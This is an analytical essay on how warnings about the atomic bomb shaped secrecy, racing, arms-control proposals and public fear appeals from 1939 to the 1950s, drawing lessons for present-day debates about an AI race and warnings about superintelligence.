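A government that believes a warning still has to choose how to respond. In January 1946 General Groves told Congress that either the world would reach a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable" agreement to outlaw atomic weapons, or the United States and its allies must have "exclusive supremacy". If such weapons were going to exist, he added, America needed "the best, the biggest and the most". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, treat this as the typical view of officials who thought first about national power. The scientists who campaigned for international control were talking about the same weapon, but differed from Groves mainly in what they believed about the Soviet Union.

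Bertrand Russell thought in both the late 1940s and 1955 that the bomb could ruin civilisation, but he drew different conclusions. At first, while the Soviet Union still had no bomb, he wanted the United States to threaten it with war, and one listener remembered him recommending an attack. By 1955 the Soviet Union had its own bomb, so the United States could no longer use a monopoly to threaten it, and Russell asked both governments to renounce war.

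A description of the danger therefore does not determine what a government should do. Getting from "this weapon could destroy us" to "build it first" requires at least three more premises.

1. A rival is able to build it soon and is trying to.
2. The rival would do more harm with it than we would.
3. Having it ourselves would prevent that harm.

The conclusion "control it together" needs different ones.

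1. No country can keep the technology to itself for long.
2. A race would leave every country worse off, including the winner.
3. Each country can check whether the others are keeping an agreement, and would rather be checked than race.

Many of the arguments for racing and for shared control are compatible. A close rival is a reason to hurry, but also a reason to think that hurrying will not produce a lasting lead. People who accept the danger disagree mostly about whether the rival would keep an agreement and whether anyone could detect a violation.

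### Szilard tries to keep a secret

Szilard first responded to the danger by trying to hide it from the people he feared. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. British physicists suspected that he wanted money. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other, but his colleagues thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and disliked secrecy on principle.

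In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi to keep fission research quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and prepare for it.

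On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris about the possible need for secrecy and said that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie. He described his own uranium work and asked for help on behalf of another refugee, but did not mention secrecy. The French had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they waited.

By the middle of March both groups knew that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Fermi gave way to a majority of his colleagues and delayed his paper, but the French published theirs. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a more careful scheme. Physicists would still send papers to the journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British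 physicists agreed to support the scheme.

Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results. He believed in open science, and he needed to publish to raise money for work on nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks the French might have found the proposal more plausible if it had come from Fermi or Niels Bohr. On 22 April the French team published the number of neutrons per fission, which suggested that a chain reaction would work. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and began a project in the war office.

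### The letter to Roosevelt

After failing to keep the idea from Germany, Szilard tried to make sure that the United States had it too. He and Albert Einstein drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. It explained that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that a single one carried by boat could destroy a port. It closed with signs of German interest, noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized and that the son of a senior German official was attached to the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American work on uranium. Einstein asked the government to secure a supply of uranium ore and speed up experiments.

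Every premise of the case for building the bomb first was either in Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt or could be taken for granted. Roosevelt did not need persuading that Hitler should not be the only one with such a bomb. The letter did not discuss what the United States should do if Germany dropped out of the race.

This letter did less to start the Manhattan Project than popular accounts, such as Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, suggest. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, but it was slow and badly run. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that the government spent about $15 million in the first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. The push to speed up came largely from Britain. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from the Nazis, worked out that a bomb might need only a pound or two of the rare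 isotope uranium-235. They told the British government that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, and that the best reply to a German one would be a threat to use a similar weapon. The British committee that followed sent its findings to Washington, where the head of the uranium committee filed them away. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in 1941 to find out why nobody had answered.

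The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on AI risk, published Katja Grace's study of whether Szilard had reduced the danger he foresaw. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusion that the letter led to the committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. On this evidence, the famous warning had rather little effect, although its argument was effective when the British repeated it with a calculation.

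### What the Germans were doing

Germany had a serious nuclear programme. By April 1942 its physicists had a small reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. According to Ord, Werner Heisenberg later saw that this had been the moment to ask for a much larger effort, but the physicists did not ask. That year the army gave up on building a bomb in time for the war. The Germans had also mismeasured graphite, which slows neutrons in a reactor, so they depended instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. Their reactor never sustained a chain reaction.

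American and British leaders did not know this. They had started their own project because they feared the German one, yet they had spied surprisingly little on it. The United States did not send a large mission to investigate it until after the Normandy landings. By then the Manhattan Project had factories, a timetable and more than 100,000 workers. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail.

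Ord nevertheless thinks that racing Germany was reasonable. The Germans had started early, and they spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb, so they could have afforded one. If the Americans had waited for proof of a German bomb, that proof might have been the destruction of a city. This argument is a good defence of the decision in 1941, but a weaker one of continuing after 1944, when the premise that Germany might build a bomb had failed.

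The race to build the bomb before Hitler also helped Stalin get one sooner. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that prominent Americans had stopped publishing and inferred that they were working on a bomb. Soviet spies then collected about 10,000 pages on how to build it, which by common estimates saved the Soviet program one to two years.

### Bohr asks for openness

Niels Bohr drew the opposite conclusion about the same weapon. He argued in 1944 that the United States should tell the Soviet Union about the project before using the bomb, and begin talks on joint control of atomic energy. He wanted a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, and warned that there would otherwise be an arms race. He did not explain how inspection would work or what would happen to existing bombs.

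Bohr put this to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. Churchill thought him close to "mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Ord says that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, and that Churchill then blocked the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe say that Bohr only thought he had made an impression, and had mostly persuaded Roosevelt that Bohr might be a security risk. The record supports Zaidi and Dafoe, because Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that September to keep the project secret and to have Bohr's activities investigated.

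In hindsight, the plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already passing on the secrets. It might also have achieved little, because Stalin already knew about the bomb and would have learned from an official announcement mainly that the Americans were willing to talk. He might not have believed that, and later events depended on the same question of trust.

### Two American plans and a Soviet one

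For a few months after Hiroshima, shared control of atomic energy was a respectable policy. Early in 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a group of consultants to design a plan for it. David Lilienthal led the group, and Oppenheimer guided it on the physics. Their March report started from the belief that inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating, because if nations kept their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out what each one was for. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else found doing such work would be breaking the rules, whatever the stated purpose.

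The authority would spread its plants among countries so that none could seize a decisive share if the scheme collapsed. Nations could still run safer reactors on "denatured" fuel, which Oppenheimer wrongly thought useless for weapons. The United States would hand over its knowledge, plants and bombs in stages, with the bombs last.

President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan.

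| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The authority owns the mines and all dangerous plants | The authority runs dangerous plants, and private firms may mine | Nations keep them |
| Early steps | Staged sharing of information | A survey of Soviet resources | Destruction of all bombs within three months |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end | Handed over at the end | Destroyed at the start |
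| Violations | Plants spread so that no country gains much by seizing them | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each country punishes its own offenders, and the veto stays |

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, explained the problem with the order of steps in Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet plan was just as lopsided, because the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

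Baruch's vanity and his fixation on the veto did not help, but Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably have failed too. By August 1945 Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets to the American air force. Many American officials were in no hurry. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, though it took only four.

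The warnings had convinced Americans that the bomb was dangerous without settling what they wanted done about it. In September 1945 about 70 per cent opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have it anyway. After the Soviet test of 1949, the hydrogen bomb had broad public support.

AI researchers draw different lessons from the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues argue, according to Hatz's review of this literature, that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The nuclear record supports both points, since the agreements that worked required less and came later, after the Soviet Union had its own weapons.

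### Three verdicts on secrecy

Grace gives Szilard the most credit. She finds that his patent achieved nothing, but that he got physicists to withhold many sensitive results, which probably slowed the German project in expectation. This may not have mattered, because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. MIRI's summary attributes the start of several national programmes to Joliot-Curie's publication. That seems too strong, because Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission, and physicists elsewhere would presumably not have needed much longer.

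Ord agrees that Szilard had successes. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the correct figure for graphite, which may have kept the Germans dependent on Norwegian heavy water. Soviet physicists did publish a good figure, but the Germans seem to have missed it. Szilard also stopped a paper that pointed towards the plutonium bomb. But Ord doubts that secrecy can hold for long against a determined rival. Trying to hide information can also reveal it. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official account of the project. It deleted a sentence about a reactor problem from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two editions line by line learned from the deletion that the problem mattered.

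Some people have proposed that a leading AI developer make its systems powerful first and work on safety just before they become dangerous. Ord estimates that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rivals would get the key ideas between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that this leaves very little time for safety work, so it has to proceed alongside the work of making the systems more powerful.

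Zaidi and Dafoe worry about what secrecy does to the government that practises it. Groves could win an argument by saying his opponents had not seen the files. Two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told the secretary of war in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years, but secrecy rules kept them from properly contesting Groves's own estimate. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, although the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

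These conclusions conflict less than they seem to because they answer different questions. Grace asks whether secrecy delayed an enemy, Ord asks how long it lasted, and Zaidi and Dafoe ask what harm it did at home. Secrecy can delay a rival's access to a particular result by a few months while leaving a government unable to judge whether it is in a race. The second effect seems more dangerous for AI because so much of the science is already public.

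### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities across the board. In 2025 the Department of Energy called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised that the United States would win. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The commission's proposal is the most direct of the three, because the commission asked the government to race to build the systems that the warnings are about.

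A public call for an AI Manhattan Project also differs from Roosevelt's project, which was secret partly to avoid spurring Germany on. The call shows China that the United States regards AI as the next atomic bomb and means to have it first. Chinese officials who were undecided now have a good argument for a project of their own.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to attack a state's superintelligence project rather than merely compete with it. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 extinction statement, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state rushing to build superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every state, or keep control and dominate the others. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either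 case, and they have the means, from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to missiles aimed at a data centre. The threat of such attacks should deter any state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers.

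To keep deterrence between AI rivals stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states state in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. It would combine these measures with controls on AI chips, to keep dangerous systems from terrorists, and with efforts to strengthen each country's own industry.

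Unlike the commission's proposal, this one takes the danger to the builder seriously, but its trigger is hard to define. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a training run that might lead to superintelligence looks much like one that will produce ordinary office software. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining the thresholds for escalation among their "wicked problems", which have no clean solution. The nuclear precedent is also less reassuring than the proposal's name suggests. Mutual assured destruction deters the use of weapons that both sides already have, while stopping a rival from getting them at all is closer to the preventive war that Russell contemplated. Under such a regime, a company that announces it is close to superintelligence, whether to warn people or to impress investors, could provoke an attack.

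Anthropic drew a different conclusion in June 2026, when it warned about AI systems that could improve themselves and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. It continued to build AI in the meantime. Critics see this as a more polite version of Groves's position, which was to prefer an agreement but want supremacy until there was one. Anthropic can reply that Groves never asked the other side's engineers to join him in stopping. The strength of that reply depends largely on how hard Anthropic works for an agreement. The 1946 negotiations give some reason to watch its efforts, because Baruch's team preferred no deal to one that required real concessions.

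### Whether the rival is close

The strongest argument for the race view is that rivals are sometimes real. Groves's complacency about the Soviet Union was as mistaken as the earlier alarm about Germany. Today, China is known to have a capable AI industry, since anyone can download Chinese models and test them.

Being late could also be a bigger disadvantage with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can strike back, which is why the Soviet Union could get the bomb four years late and still deter an attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops giving an advantage. Holding back may also only postpone the problem. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at once, and that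 pauses in AI might have a similar effect.

The case against racing starts with the third premise, that having the technology oneself prevents the harm. The owner of an atomic bomb could control it. The closest exception was in 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. Calculations eased that worry, and the work continued. Nobody has yet produced a corresponding calculation for superintelligence, and if people cannot control it, the winner of the race gains nothing.

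Whether racing is the better choice depends partly on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 30 per cent chance of getting superintelligence alone if the United States holds back, and a 10 per cent chance if it races. Suppose too that racing adds 10 percentage points to the chance that somebody loses control of the technology. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is the better choice, because it removes 20 points of one danger and adds 10 of the other. Racing becomes the worse choice once loss of control is more than twice as bad as a rival's victory, and a person who believes the extinction warnings will judge it to be much worse than that.

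The first premise, that a rival is racing, also deserves checking, and in 1939 hardly anyone checked it. In the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. China's good models are evidence that it could race, but they do not show that its government is making an all-out attempt at superintelligence, just as Germany's good physicists did not show that it was building a bomb.

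### A warning that does not advertise

The nuclear episodes suggest that, to avoid prompting officials to race for a technology, a warning would above all have to explain how the technology would endanger its owner. A government might want a weapon that could destroy a port, but nobody wants a system that neither its developers nor the government could stop once it was running. The speaker would need to support that claim with tests that others can repeat.

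If the warner thinks a rival is close, the warning should include the evidence and say what should happen if it turns out to be wrong. If Einstein's letter had asked for spies in Germany as well as uranium, and for a review if the Germans gave up, Roosevelt would at least have had a reason to check whether they had. The warner should also ask for something the rival could accept without trusting anyone's good intentions. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to go first, but a warner could instead ask for limits that both sides reach at the same time and can both verify.

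A warning's audience matters as much as its wording. A warning that goes only to one's own government is almost bound to become a plan for that government, as Szilard's did. In 1947 he instead published an open letter to Stalin in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asking him to speak directly to the American people. The Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for it. An AI researcher can address both the Chinese and American governments at far less risk. Joliot-Curie's refusal suggests that it would help if the best-known people in the field signed, and if all the leading laboratories committed themselves before asking anyone else to.

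Even a warning like that gives rivals some information. Ord thinks one of the most valuable secrets of the Manhattan Project was that a bomb could be built, because governments hesitate to spend a fortune on something that may not work. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that it worked, and Stalin immediately expanded the Soviet programme. AI companies have said publicly for years that superintelligence is feasible and that they intend to build it, so a researcher who warns that the companies don't know how to control it gives a rival very little useful information.

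## Fear as a means of persuasion

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to make people act against it. It usually takes the form "unless you do this, something terrible will happen." The action can be almost anything, and *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* gives examples that include buying, voting and believing. Information about a danger doesn't have to include a call to action. A physicist who gives the distance at which an atomic explosion will knock down a brick house is informing people. If he puts the reader's own house at that distance, describes the family inside and asks the reader to write to a senator, he is making a fear appeal, even if all his facts are true.

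Many frightening messages describe a threat without recommending an action. The 2023 statement on extinction from AI called for making the risk a global priority but gave the ordinary reader nothing to do. The atomic scientists did ask for international control of atomic energy, but they found it much easier to convince people of the threat than to interest them in the remedy.

### The campaign of 1945 to 1947

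The scientists and their supporters thought that if enough Americans understood and feared what an atomic war would do to them, they would demand the abolition of atomic weapons, and their government would have to respond. The Catholic journal *Commonweal* wrote that fear "may do what sheer morality could never do". Boyer shows that the activists discussed this strategy openly. One veteran of the Manhattan Project wrote in November 1945 that only "the preaching of doom" could rally the public, and the office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and add some science.

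In January 1946 *Collier's* published an article by Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had worked on the bomb project at Columbia University. It began "I write this to frighten you", and went on to say that all the scientists he knew were frightened too. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) reports that the movement also hired a publicist, Michael Amrine, and published articles under prominent scientists' names in magazines as different as *Life* and *The Rotarian*.

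Scientists' groups also helped write radio programmes. In one, broadcast by a Chicago station early in 1946, an atomic attack destroys the city, nobody tries to identify or bury the bodies, and troops keep the survivors from returning. In 1947 *Reader's Digest* published "Mist of Death over New York", in which 389,101 New Yorkers are dead or missing within six weeks, a figure nobody could have calculated so exactly. Some of the dead are looters shot by the National Guard. That May an editor at the magazine asked Oppenheimer to help with a similar article, and wanted to make it as sensational as possible within the limits of facts "which are true or which could be true", a standard that left much room for speculation.

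*Life* had already published the best-known of these scenarios, "The 36-Hour War", on 19 November 1945. In it, rockets from secret bases in equatorial Africa hit thirteen American targets and kill about ten million people. Defensive rockets stop only a few. Enemy troops land, the death toll reaches 40 million, and every city of more than 50,000 people lies in ruins. The article then describes an American victory in a few sentences. Wellerstein (2013), in *The 36-Hour War*, suspects that an editor wanted a less grim ending, and wonders whether readers were more likely to support international control, want better defences or just be afraid.

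Boyer discusses this story together with the scientists' articles, but *Life* took it from a report by General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces. Arnold mentioned stopping other countries from making atomic weapons as one possible defence, but he thought the best protection was the ability to hit back. Pictures of a ruined New York could therefore be used to argue for a bigger air force just as well as for international control.

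Arnold also wrote a chapter of *One World or None*, the scientists' own book, which came out on 18 March 1946. It cost a dollar in paperback and sold nearly 100,000 copies. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had seen the ruins of Hiroshima, spent most of his chapter on an imaginary explosion over New York, because Americans knew what New York looked like. Louis Ridenour argued that no defence would be good enough, since it would be unacceptable for even a few bombs to get through. Edward Condon wrote about bombs hidden in pianos and filing cabinets. Other chapters were much calmer. Eugene Wigner explained fission by comparing it to burning coal, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that another industrial country could build a bomb in about six years.

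Drueding sees the book mainly as education. Its contributors believed that anyone who understood the facts would reach their political conclusions, which she suspects was naive. TIME's *World War III Preview* called it a "calm, hair-raising warning", which seems about right. Its last chapter asked readers to discuss the book with friends, send for more literature and tell their senators and congressmen how serious the problem was. It did not ask them to support a particular plan, partly because the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had reached the secretary of state only the day before. Later radio appeals did ask listeners to support the report.

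The choice in the book's title was already familiar. Jacobs's *Learning the Wrong Lessons from Hiroshima* describes a "fork in the road" story that religious, military and political leaders told within weeks of the bombings: people could either abolish major war or destroy civilisation. That story leaves out a third possibility, that governments keep the weapons and hope never to use them. Most Americans came to accept something like this.

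Some people objected to the campaign while it was still going on. Niels Bohr wanted to emphasise what countries could gain by cooperating. Lewis Mumford, a historian and critic who shared the scientists' fear of the bomb, complained in 1946 that the louder they shouted, "the more inaudible their voices become". David Lilienthal, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1947 that Americans had heard almost nothing but horror stories for two years, and that people scared out of their wits could not think. His job included promoting peaceful atomic energy, which gave him a reason to say so. Mumford expected the warnings to make people stop listening, whereas Lilienthal expected them to cause hysteria.

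### What Americans told the Cornell interviewers

Researchers checked some of this while the campaign was under way. Early in 1946 a committee of the Social Science Research Council proposed a national study of what Americans thought about the bomb, and two foundations paid for it through Cornell University. The researchers planned it around the first peacetime atomic tests, which the navy held at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and surveyed people in June, before the tests, and again in August, after them. They combined ordinary polling with longer interviews in which people could explain themselves. *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reported both, and Eberhart (1947), who worked on the interviews, summarised them for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

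Ninety-eight per cent of the public had heard of the atomic bomb, including people who had never heard of the United Nations, and nearly everyone described the bomb as enormously destructive. Drueding writes that the Bikini tests damaged the movement, because the first bomb sank only a few ships and newspapers concluded that the scientists had exaggerated. But the interviews show that many people, though surprised that more ships hadn't sunk, still believed the bomb was unlike any other weapon.

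The interviewers asked how worried people in the country were about the bomb, and then, "How about yourself?" Half said they were not worried at all. Many others said they worried very little, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

Only one in seven of the unworried half gave a reason for thinking the danger was small, such as that America alone had the bomb or would find a defence. A smaller group felt personally safe because they were old or lived somewhere they thought nobody would attack. Most of the rest accepted that the bomb was dangerous, but said that worrying about something they couldn't help was useless, that they were too busy, or that the problem belonged to the government and the scientists. A man who earned a dollar a bushel picking apples said, "Let it come." Another person said, "I let the government worry about it."

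The unworried also held roughly the same beliefs about the bomb as the worried quarter did. When interviewers asked how long other countries would need to build one, only 2 per cent of the public said it would never happen, and only 5 per cent said ten years or "a long time". People were more hopeful about defence. Well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence before anyone else had the bomb, mostly because of their great faith in American science. On this point the scientists had failed to get their message across. But the unworried were only slightly more hopeful than the worried, so more facts about the danger would probably not have made them worry much more.

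The public knew much less about the remedy than about the threat. A third could not say what the United Nations was for, even in the most general terms. Those who had some idea overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb, which most of them thought meant handing the secret to foreigners. Many had just said that foreigners would soon have the bomb anyway. Eberhart observes that people can accept a fact without using it in their thinking.

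Some people even found the bomb's power reassuring. They reasoned that no government would dare start a war if such a weapon might be used against it. This is the argument for deterrence, and a listener could draw it directly from a vivid description of an atomic attack.

The campaign may also have reached fewer people than its reputation suggests. Fewer than four in ten Americans said they listened to radio programmes about world affairs, and less than 1 per cent had got most of their information about the bomb from books. Sales of 100,000 copies were good for a book about physics, but amounted to less than one copy for every thousand Americans.

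The bomb was also not much on people's minds. In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, pollsters asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country in the coming year. Forty-two per cent said jobs, 32 per cent said strikes and labour troubles, and 2 per cent said controlling the atomic bomb. The poll came before most of the scientists' campaign, but the interviews the following summer suggest that the campaign had not made the bomb a daily concern. This evidence supports Mumford's prediction more than Lilienthal's. Eberhart warned, however, that a threatening incident involving the bomb would certainly produce a strong reaction.

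### Whether the campaign helped the bigger bomb

Boyer thinks the campaign's main effect was probably to increase support for stockpiling nuclear weapons. He argues that the scientists had taught Americans to be terrified of atomic attack, and that when the hope of international control disappeared, terrified people wanted more and bigger weapons than the Russians had. He published this argument in the *Bulletin* in January 1986, after hearing Helen Caldicott, a paediatrician and campaigner for the Freeze, describe to a Wisconsin audience how children would die in a nuclear war. Boyer himself campaigned for the Freeze, but he admits that Caldicott's talk reminded him of the sermons about hell he had heard as a boy.

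His strongest evidence comes from Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin*. In January 1951, as Americans were calling for the use of atomic bombs in Korea, Rabinowitch wrote that the scientists' campaign had left the public "half-educated", because people had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation offered the best way out. He thought the scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational and had instead frightened many of them into "abject fear or blind hatred".

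Rabinowitch had helped run the campaign and had every reason to defend it, so his verdict deserves some weight. The Cornell interviews strongly support his claim that the public learned about the danger but not the remedy. His claim that the resulting fear made people want more weapons is much harder to establish.

Most Americans wanted to keep the bomb to themselves before the scientists' campaign began, so the campaign cannot have created that preference, though it did fail to change it. Polls in August and September 1945 had already shown large majorities for the atomic bombings and against sharing the secret. The scientists said almost nothing in public until October, because the War Department had asked them to be discreet.

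Later events are a simpler explanation for the demand for bigger weapons. Many of the scientists had stopped campaigning by 1947. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1949, and President Truman approved the hydrogen bomb five months after that test. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. These events could easily have convinced someone who had never read Urey that the United States needed stronger weapons. Boyer uses Soviet policy and anti-communism to explain why the scientists lost influence, but gives them less weight when he explains the arms race.

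In January 1951, Gallup found that half of Americans would feel unsafe where they lived in an atomic war. In the same survey, 67 per cent thought the United States should drop an atomic bomb first in an all-out war with Russia, and 20 per cent would use it only if Russia had done so first. Fear may have caused the support for striking first, but the overall percentages cannot show that. One would have to compare people who felt safe with people who did not. If Boyer is right, city-dwellers, who felt less safe than people in small communities, should also have been keener to strike first.

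It is also unclear whether enough people were afraid. Only a quarter of the public admitted to being worried in 1946. In the summer of 1954, after the United States had begun testing hydrogen bombs, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed a poll of 6,500 Americans and found that 8 per cent worried most about war and other world problems, while 1 per cent listed communism (The Harvard Crimson's *Not Many Worry About War*). These findings count equally against Boyer's account and the view that mass hysteria about communists caused the arms race. Most people probably supported bigger weapons as they do most foreign policies, by giving a pollster a quick answer about something they seldom considered.

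A weaker version of Boyer's thesis still holds. The campaign could help the weapons programme without terrifying people, as long as it convinced them that the bomb was overwhelmingly powerful, which it at least helped to do. People who believed that and distrusted the Soviet Union could reasonably conclude that the bomb would keep them safe. The campaign probably added some support for the hydrogen bomb, but much less than Stalin's actions did.

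### What psychologists found

Unlike historical evidence, experiments can separate the effects of a message from the effects of events. Psychologists began testing fear appeals in the early 1950s. *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications* (Janis and Feshbach, 1953) compared three versions of a fifteen-minute illustrated lecture on tooth decay for high-school students. All three gave the same information and the same advice about brushing, but they differed in how frightening they were. The most frightening version, which dwelt on pain and diseased mouths, worried the students most but was the least effective. A week later, the net share of students who had moved towards the recommended habits was 36 per cent for the mildest lecture and 8 per cent for the strongest.

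Janis and Feshbach thought that frightened people who are given no relief defend themselves against the message. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions they identified. People may stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or avoid the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the threat. These reactions look very similar to what Mumford had described seven years earlier.

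Other psychologists soon got the opposite result. Howard Leventhal and his colleagues tried to persuade Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots, and *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* reports that a high-fear message worked better than a moderate one. Leventhal's most useful finding was that practical instructions made students more likely to act. In one version of the experiment, only about 3 per cent of the students who read a frightening booklet went for the shot, compared with about 28 per cent when the booklet also included a campus map showing the health centre and asked them to plan when they would go. The students were seniors and must already have known where the health centre was, so the instructions helped by turning a vague intention into a specific plan.

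In 1992 the communications scholar Kim Witte combined these results in a model that health campaigners still use. According to Witte, people who meet a frightening message first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the proposed action works and whether they are able to take it. People who think they can do something try to control the danger, while the rest try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or getting angry with whoever raised it.

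Witte's model fits the Cornell interviews well. The scientists had described the largest threat anyone had heard of, and the remedy depended on Stalin. The apple picker who said there was no use worrying judged his own influence fairly accurately, because he could write to his congressman but had little reason to think that this would put Soviet uranium mines under international ownership.

The pooled evidence supports the model less well. A 2015 meta-analysis of 127 papers, with more than 27,000 participants, found that fear appeals have a positive average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour of 0.29 standard deviations. If willingness to act follows a bell curve, about 61 per cent of people who got a frightening message would be more willing to act than the median person who did not. That effect is modest but would still be useful to a health department. It was roughly twice as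 large when the message told people that they could do something effective. Messages without such a statement did not backfire on average, although a strict reading of Witte predicts that they would. The analysis also did not support the idea that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a debate over fear appeals that has continued among psychologists for decades. Public bodies are divided too. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance opposes them. One reason for the disagreement is that it is easier to change what people think than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of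 the studies measured behaviour. It tested a flipchart about tetanus with and without a fear appeal, and the same number of people got vaccinated in both cases.

These experiments also differ from arms control campaigns because in most of them the frightened person can remove the danger alone, often in an afternoon, for example by getting vaccinated. No individual can remove the danger of nuclear war or superintelligence. The average effect of 0.29 is therefore probably too high an estimate for campaigns that ask people to influence a government, and the evidence that fear does not backfire may not apply to them.

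Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, explained public calm differently. He used the term psychic numbing for the loss of feeling in people who face a threat too large to take in. The survivors had shut off their emotions because they could not have functioned otherwise, and Lifton came to think that people who merely lived under the threat of nuclear war did something similar. In his view, the half of Americans who told Cornell's interviewers they weren't worried may have been hiding their fear, even from themselves.

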